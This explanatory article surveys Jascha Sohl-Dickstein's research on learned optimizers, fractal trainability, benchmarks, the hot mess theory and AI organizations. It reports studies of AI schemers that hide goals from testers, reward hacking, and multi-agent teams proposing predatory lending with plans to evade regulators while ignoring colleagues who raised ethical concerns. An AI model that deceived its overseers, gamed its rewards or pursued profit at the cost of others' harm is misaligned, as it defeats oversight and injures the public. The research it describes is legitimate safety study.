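In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) took this approach much further than anyone had before. Their optimizer had two levels. For each block of weights in the model, a fairly large network took as input summary statistics, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It generated a tiny network, with only four units in each hidden layer, that computed the update for each weight. This kept the computation per weight low. The team meta-trained VeLO on a huge variety of small, artificially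 generated problems for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's AI chips. This took about 4,000 chip-months in total, which Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put at roughly ten times the compute used for GPT-3.

The main test used 83 tasks, each small enough to run on one chip in under an hour. The team ran VeLO for 10,000 steps and counted how many steps Adam, with the best of 15 learning rates, would need to reach the same loss. VeLO was faster on every task, more than four times faster on about half of them, and more than sixteen times faster on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of a stronger hand-designed optimizer. VeLO had also learned behaviors that nobody had programmed, such as increasing its step size early on and shrinking it towards the end.

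The paper was frank about where VeLO failed:

- **Large models.** It fell behind tuned optimizers above about 500 million parameters, and was unstable on a language model with 8 billion.
- **Long runs.** Its advantage faded as training approached 200,000 steps, the most it had met in meta-training.
- **Continued training.** It needed to know the number of steps in advance and coped badly when a run was extended.
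- **Reinforcement learning.** It did worse than Adam at teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and in one version the robot learned only to stand still.

The first of these mattered most in practice, because a faster optimizer would save the most money on large models. An independent test then cast doubt on the smaller cases too. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimizers on four tasks from an industry benchmark. VeLO did better in only some of the comparisons, even though they left the other optimizers at their default settings. Its final training loss on ImageNet was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam, though it had the lowest training loss on a task involving graphs of molecules. They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, since its results depended heavily on the number of training steps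 specified in advance. It met the target in time on one task only when given the shorter step count, and on another only when given the longer one.

Rezk and colleagues suggested that the original 83 tasks had made VeLO look better than it was because they resembled its meta-training problems. That seems likely, since Metz and colleagues themselves described the tasks as similar to those used in meta-training. Four tasks are a small sample, but they were more relevant to a prospective user.

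Later work has pursued the same idea with far less compute. In *Celo* (2025), Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues meta-trained an optimizer in 24 GPU-hours. Its 2026 successor, Celo2, needed only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training on 8-by-8-pixel images, yet it trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and beat VeLO on it. The improvement came largely from rescaling each update to a standard size and letting the user set the learning rate, which meant giving up VeLO's aim of an optimizer with nothing to tune. The result suggests that VeLO was limited more by its design than by a shortage of compute.

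### The fractal edge of training

Sohl-Dickstein's work on meta-training led him to look more closely at why small changes to a training run's settings can have large effects. If the learning rate is too high, the weights grow without limit and training diverges. The best settings usually lie just short of that point. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (2024), his only solo paper on the subject in this period, he mapped the border between settings where training succeeds and settings where it fails.

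Sohl-Dickstein had noticed that training a neural network resembles generating the Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal. To draw the set, a computer repeats $z \to z^2 + c$ and marks the values of $c$ for which $z$ stays bounded. Gradient descent also repeats one function, $W \to W - \eta\,g(W)$, and either settles down or diverges depending on the learning rate $\eta$.

His network was tiny, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. He gave its two layers separate learning rates and trained it for about 500 steps at every point on a 4,096-by-4,096 grid of the two rates. Each run used the same starting weights and data, and one image took almost 17 million runs. He then zoomed in on the border about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time, and kept finding new detail until he reached the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

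He repeated the experiment with different activation functions, with a single training example, and with random batches of data. In another version, he varied a setting for the initial weights instead of one of the learning rates. The border was fractal in all six conditions, across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale. He measured its dimension by counting how many boxes it touches as the boxes shrink. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a border crinkled enough to fill the plane has dimension 2. His values ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025).

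Sohl-Dickstein's companion blog post, *Neural network training makes beautiful fractals* (2024), uses the fractal border to explain why learned optimizers are hard to train. Meta-training searches for the settings that train fastest, which takes it towards the border, where the slope it follows changes wildly at every scale. The explanation is plausible, but he tested only very small networks and chose by hand which stretches of border to examine. He also pointed out that some stretches cannot be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is close to zero, the problem reduces to linear regression, which has a simple exact solution.

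Follow-up work indicates that even simple systems can have fractal borders. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) showed that adding a cosine ripple to very simple loss functions produced such borders once the ripple was strong enough to create dips in the curve. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* found fractal-like borders in small versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models.

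### Measuring language models

By 2022 Sohl-Dickstein was also working on tests for language models, whose abilities were outgrowing existing ones. He helped organise BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, whose name is a reference to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Some 450 authors at 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from linguistics and physics to chess and social bias. Human raters also attempted the tasks for comparison.

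The 2022 paper reported that models improved steadily with size but still did poorly, both in absolute terms and compared with the raters. Scores tended to improve smoothly on tasks that relied on knowledge. On other tasks, often those with several steps or all-or-nothing marking, scores stayed near zero and then jumped at a certain size. Such jumps can happen on multi-step tasks because improvements on each step compound. A model that gets each step right half the time solves a five-step problem 3% of the time. At 80% per step it solves 33%, and at 95% it solves 77%. The paper also found that social bias usually grew with model size when the context was ambiguous, though careful prompting could reduce it.

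The BIG-bench paper's assessment of the models was soon out of date. Google's PaLM beat the average human score on a set of 58 BIG-bench tasks in April 2022, two months before the paper came out. That October, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 tasks on which models had still trailed the average rater. When they prompted OpenAI's Codex to write out its reasoning, it beat the average rater on 17 of them. By 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on many of the 23, and Google DeepMind released a harder replacement. Because BIG-bench was public, its tasks could also end up in training data. OpenAI left it out of its GPT-4 results in 2023 because parts of it had accidentally been included in the model's training data.

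*Levels of AGI* (2023) tried to define a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would not go out of date, as a fixed set of tasks does. Meredith Ringel Morris was the first of its eight authors and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the last; dblp lists Sohl-Dickstein second. The paper rates a system by how well it does compared with people (performance) and how wide a range of tasks it can do (generality), which makes AGI a matter of degree. The table gives the paper's levels with some of its examples.

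| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL·E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
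| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

The general column covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A separate scale describes autonomy, from a tool under a person's full control to an independent agent, because a system's risk depends on how people use it as well as on what it can do. The scheme makes arguments about AGI more precise because people can say which level they mean. But the paper provided no test to settle which tasks count or how many a system has to pass. The ratings in the last column describe the chatbots of late 2023, and later models are far stronger.

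### Two essays on what could go wrong

Sohl-Dickstein also began a blog for ideas he considered "too weird, incomplete, or off-topic" for academic papers. *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022) starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He proposed a "strong version", in which optimising the measure hard enough makes results worse on the real goal. For example, schools judged by test scores may teach the test at the expense of the skills behind it. He saw the same effect in overfitting, where a machine learning model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. He suggested borrowing remedies from machine learning, such as adding noise (setting exams at random times) or stopping early (suspending trading when markets become too volatile). He feared that AI would make society more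 efficient at pursuing thousands of flawed targets at once.

The law is too strong as he worded it. It says that the goal "will grow worse", but his own illustration includes an exception. Of the three models he fitted to ten data points, one with ten parameters swung wildly between the points, but one with 10,000 passed through them all smoothly. He also conceded that his social examples were "possibly facile". The concern has better support for AI systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied the models that stand in for human judges when developers train chatbots. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they measured how optimizing too hard for a high score from such a model can lower quality by the true standard.

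*Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk* (2023) describes a wider range of his fears, including personalised manipulation, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, surveillance, and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. He argued mainly that these would arrive together, and that the earlier ones could damage the institutions needed to deal with the later ones. Even someone who cares only about human extinction therefore has reason to work on the nearer problems. He guessed that broadly human-level AI was between four and forty years away, and expected AI to do far more good than harm. He thought it unlikely that a superintelligent AI would cause disaster by single-mindedly pursuing the wrong goal, partly because of his "hot mess" theory, proposed six months earlier, that smarter systems behave less consistently.

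## Anthropic and research on how AI fails, 2023 to 2026

### The hot mess theory

In March 2023, while still at Google, Sohl-Dickstein published a blog essay called *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He was responding to a well-known argument that a superintelligent AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it effectively enough to cause a catastrophe. In the standard example, a company tells such an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI overthrows governments so it can cover the Earth in paperclip factories.

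Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that the argument rests on an unstated assumption, that an AI will become more coherent as it becomes more intelligent. An agent is coherent to the extent that its behaviour looks like the pursuit of one consistent goal. He proposed the reverse, that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. People seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their aims change and they sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehaved, they hardly ever seemed to be pursuing another goal. Their mistakes were poorly thought out and depended on details such as the wording of the prompt. He also argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strict constraint and should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex.

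To test the idea, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked.) He did not tell them his hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This was true separately of living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models.

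He called this a pilot study, and it was a weak test. The people ranking coherence disagreed widely, perhaps because his question combined several ideas: whether an entity seems to optimise one fixed thing, whether its goals are consistent, and whether it undermines itself. A large company, for example, can have many unrelated goals and still pursue each well. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may mistake behaviour they do not understand for incoherence. Crows, for example, might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of their actions.

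Even if the correlation is real, a less coherent AI could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein described an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes five times as effective. He acknowledged this and said researchers should measure it.

### The move to Anthropic

Sohl-Dickstein left Google for Anthropic in 2024 or early 2025. In an undated dinner invitation, Bain Capital Ventures wrote that he had "recently joined Anthropic" after nearly a decade at Google, and that guests might recently have seen his 2024 work on fractals. When he gave a talk at MIT in August 2025, *Advice for a (young) investigator*, the moderator introduced him as a research scientist at Anthropic. He was still there in 2026, when Anthropic named him as a potential mentor for research fellows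 starting in May and July.

The fellowship gives people outside the company a stipend, a computing budget and a staff mentor. Two members of the first group, Alexander Hägele of EPFL in Switzerland and Aryo Pradipta Gema of the University of Edinburgh, worked with Sohl-Dickstein in summer 2025 on experiments on the hot mess theory. Henry Sleight and Ethan Perez also co-authored the resulting paper.

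### Measuring inconsistent errors

The survey had measured opinions about coherence. For a more objective measure, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to the same model many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has a lot of variance. The team defined error-incoherence as the fraction of the error that comes from variance. If bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, the total error is 0.1 and error-incoherence is 0.9.

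For multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of this formula for probabilities. Let $f$ be the probabilities that a model gives to the options on one attempt, and let $\bar f$ be their average over many attempts. (The average is taken over logarithms, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(\text{correct})\big] = \underbrace{-\log \bar f(\text{correct})}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}},$$

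where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of mismatch as in Sohl-Dickstein's earlier work. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 80% on half its attempts and 20% on the other half. The average is 50%, so bias² is 0.69. The variance is 0.22, and error-incoherence is about 0.24.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They answered questions about science (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI safety, and tried to fix faults in real software (SWE-bench). The team generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the software tasks, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and measured how far it fell short of passing them all.

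Their clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as reasoning grew longer. When they grouped questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Part of this rise may reflect difficulty, since models reason longer about harder questions. The team also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had much higher error-incoherence.

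Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error-incoherence. Averaging several answers helped more. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. In the example with bias² of 0.01 and variance of 0.09, averaging nine answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 0.5. But averaging has limited use for an AI acting in the world, because it often cannot undo an action and try again.

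Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy.

The team also trained small transformers of various sizes to imitate the steps an optimizer takes towards the minimum of a function, to test whether models learn the right target before they learn to pursue a target reliably. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they do.

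Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections and a revision

Critics objected that a ratio is a poor measure of how dangerous the consistent part of the error is. If a model's variance falls from 0.09 to 0.01 while its consistent error (bias²) stays at 0.01, its error-incoherence drops from 0.9 to 0.5. A very capable AI could also have error-incoherence close to 1 and still do great harm through the small share of its errors that is consistent.

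Bias is also a poor measure of whether a model has a wrong goal. If the model in the two-option example gave the right answer a probability of 50% every time, its error-incoherence would be zero, even though it was only unsure of the answer. Small models in the optimizer experiment had high bias because they lacked skill. Variance isn't always a fault either, since a good poker player bluffs at random.

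Critics also accused the team of assuming that there would be no schemers, meaning AIs that behave well under testing so that they can pursue a hidden goal later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that schemers fit the framework, because an AI that consistently brings about an unwanted outcome has high bias. That is true by definition, but it does not help detect schemers. A schemer would answer ordinary benchmark questions as well as it could, and its bias would appear only in situations where it acted on its hidden goal. The paper's benchmarks contain few such situations, if any.

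Critics also disputed the team's theoretical argument. The team had argued that systems that optimise one fixed goal are a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, so developers should not expect to get one without considerable effort. Critics answered that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, which developers do build. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said his point was that almost every useful property takes work. He added that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall but make little effort to change the mix of bias and variance in those errors. He also expected measured trends to be a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments.

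He conceded that the team had written its blog post about the paper too hastily. The team revised the post and the paper, replacing the broad word "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" and making clear that the measure is separate from how often a model fails. In the revised abstract, Hägele and colleagues say that the effect of model size depends on the experiment. They also warn that if developers train an AI towards a badly chosen goal, consistent error could dominate as the model improves. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which an AI finds ways to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

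The finding about long reasoning is well supported for the models and tasks the team tested. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligent AI, because the tests all had known right answers and gave the models little reason to pursue their own goals.

### Teams of AI agents

In his 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether organisations' internal rules let them pursue a goal more coherently than their members could alone. If so, he suggested, AI developers might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make each model more powerful. At Anthropic, he helped to test what such teams do as the last author of *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They defined an AI organization as a group of AI agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal.

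The study covered 12 tasks in two settings. In the first, a simulated consultancy received ten requests for business proposals, each modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. Its agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and they communicated by email. In the second setting, a software team had a project manager, who divided up the work, and coders, who approved one another's code. It had two tasks:

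- **News recommendations.** The team had to choose articles that would attract as many views as possible. The data included fake news, which tended to attract more views.
- **Sepsis treatment.** The team had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the lowest average cost. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

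Shen and colleagues scored each result for business success and for ethics. In the consultancy tasks, an AI grader judged ethics by a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. For comparison, they gave each task to a single agent using the same model. In the consultancy tasks, they told this agent to simulate a discussion between the roles before writing its proposal.

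One request came from a regional bank that wanted to make more money from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial-health programmes instead. Shen and colleagues report that the AI organization proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, along with a plan to minimise scrutiny from regulators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the AI organization scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

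The table shows how much higher or lower the AI organizations scored than single agents, using Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (10 scenarios) | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

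Shen and colleagues identified two likely causes from the agents' messages. The first was the division of labour. An agent with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did that job without considering the ethics of the whole plan, whereas a single agent saw the whole problem. On the news task, single agents usually added hard-coded safeguards against misinformation, while teams almost never did.

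The second cause was poor coordination. In the consultancy, agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, then stopped including those colleagues. In one run of the news task, a coder approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm. Simple attempts to add more review did not close the gap.

For Opus 4.1, more frequent refusals explained only about a fifth of single agents' advantage on ethics. A refusal earned a perfect ethics score, so the team removed all refusals in a revised version of the paper. The gap then fell from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the rubric's original scale of 1 to 7.

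Crowdworkers with no special training in ethics also rated 74 of the proposals, without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for AI organizations. The AI grader's averages were 0.85 and 0.42, so its scores somewhat exaggerated the gap.

The researchers tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that structure made little difference. The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps as large as Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. With GPT-5-mini, single agents were much more effective than teams because the model often failed to format emails correctly.

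The results support the team's main recommendation to test AI organizations separately from the models in them. They do not show that teamwork generally makes AI less ethical. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on 11 of the 12 tasks combined, and all the models date from 2025.

### Advice on timelines, careers and policy

In August 2025, Sohl-Dickstein gave a talk at MIT on how young scientists should plan for advanced AI, and mentioned early results from the AI organizations study. The talk's full title refers to "the first and last days of the Anthropocene". The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the geological epoch of human-driven change, which he suggested could be short if people soon stop being the main intellects driving change. He spoke on the same subject at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, again under the title *Advice for a (young) investigator*.

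Sohl-Dickstein expected AI to be able to do people's intellectual work in roughly two to five years, or between 2027 and 2030. Two years earlier, in his essay on the diversity of AI risks, he had guessed four to forty years. Although he had co-written *Levels of AGI*, he did not think the exact definition of AGI mattered much. He compared it to the question of which early aircraft could really fly, which he said people might once have argued over but which soon became silly.

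He based much of his case on trends. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁷ operations in a lifetime, only slightly more than the computation used to train the largest models. AI systems were also passing human scores on new benchmarks faster and faster, including on parts of BIG-bench, which he had helped to organise. When audience members asked whether benchmarks reflect useful work, he admitted that his answer was partly based on "vibes", but argued that the progress was too broad to be a quirk of particular tests. He accepted that exponential growth must end eventually, but saw no sign that it would end before AI reached human level.

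He put most weight on measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In the data he presented, that length was doubling about every seven months. He extrapolated that models would manage a full day's work at that success rate in early 2027, and at a higher rate perhaps in 2028.

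He advised researchers to take such forecasts seriously when choosing projects, because they might work for two years on a problem that AI could by then solve in three days. He first asks how much good a project would do if it worked perfectly, and then whether it would still matter by the time he finished. He also considers how soon he would know if the idea was failing, and why he would be the right person for it.

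He thinks the question researchers most often forget to ask is how many other people are doing the same thing. He considers it a bad sign if everyone immediately agrees that a project is a good idea, because ten other people are probably already working on it. He told his audience to choose weirder projects, but he also thought that rapid progress favours large, focused collaborations over open-ended exploration, a conclusion he found "horrifying". He recommended subjects including AI for science, safety research, and how groups of AI agents behave.

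He supported laws that would require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to publish the results and their precautions. He also wanted legal protection against AI-driven manipulation, and some form of universal income for people whose jobs AI takes over.

To pay for that income, he suggested taxing the tokens, or pieces of text, that AI models generate. He thought Anthropic would support such a tax but said he could not speak for the company. He argued that a single company that gave its profits away would soon fall behind its rivals, whereas a tax would apply to all of them. He would probably exempt the tokens models use for internal reasoning, because taxing them would encourage companies to compress the reasoning until people could no longer read it. The exemption would reduce the revenue, though, since models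 that reason at length produce much of their text before they answer.
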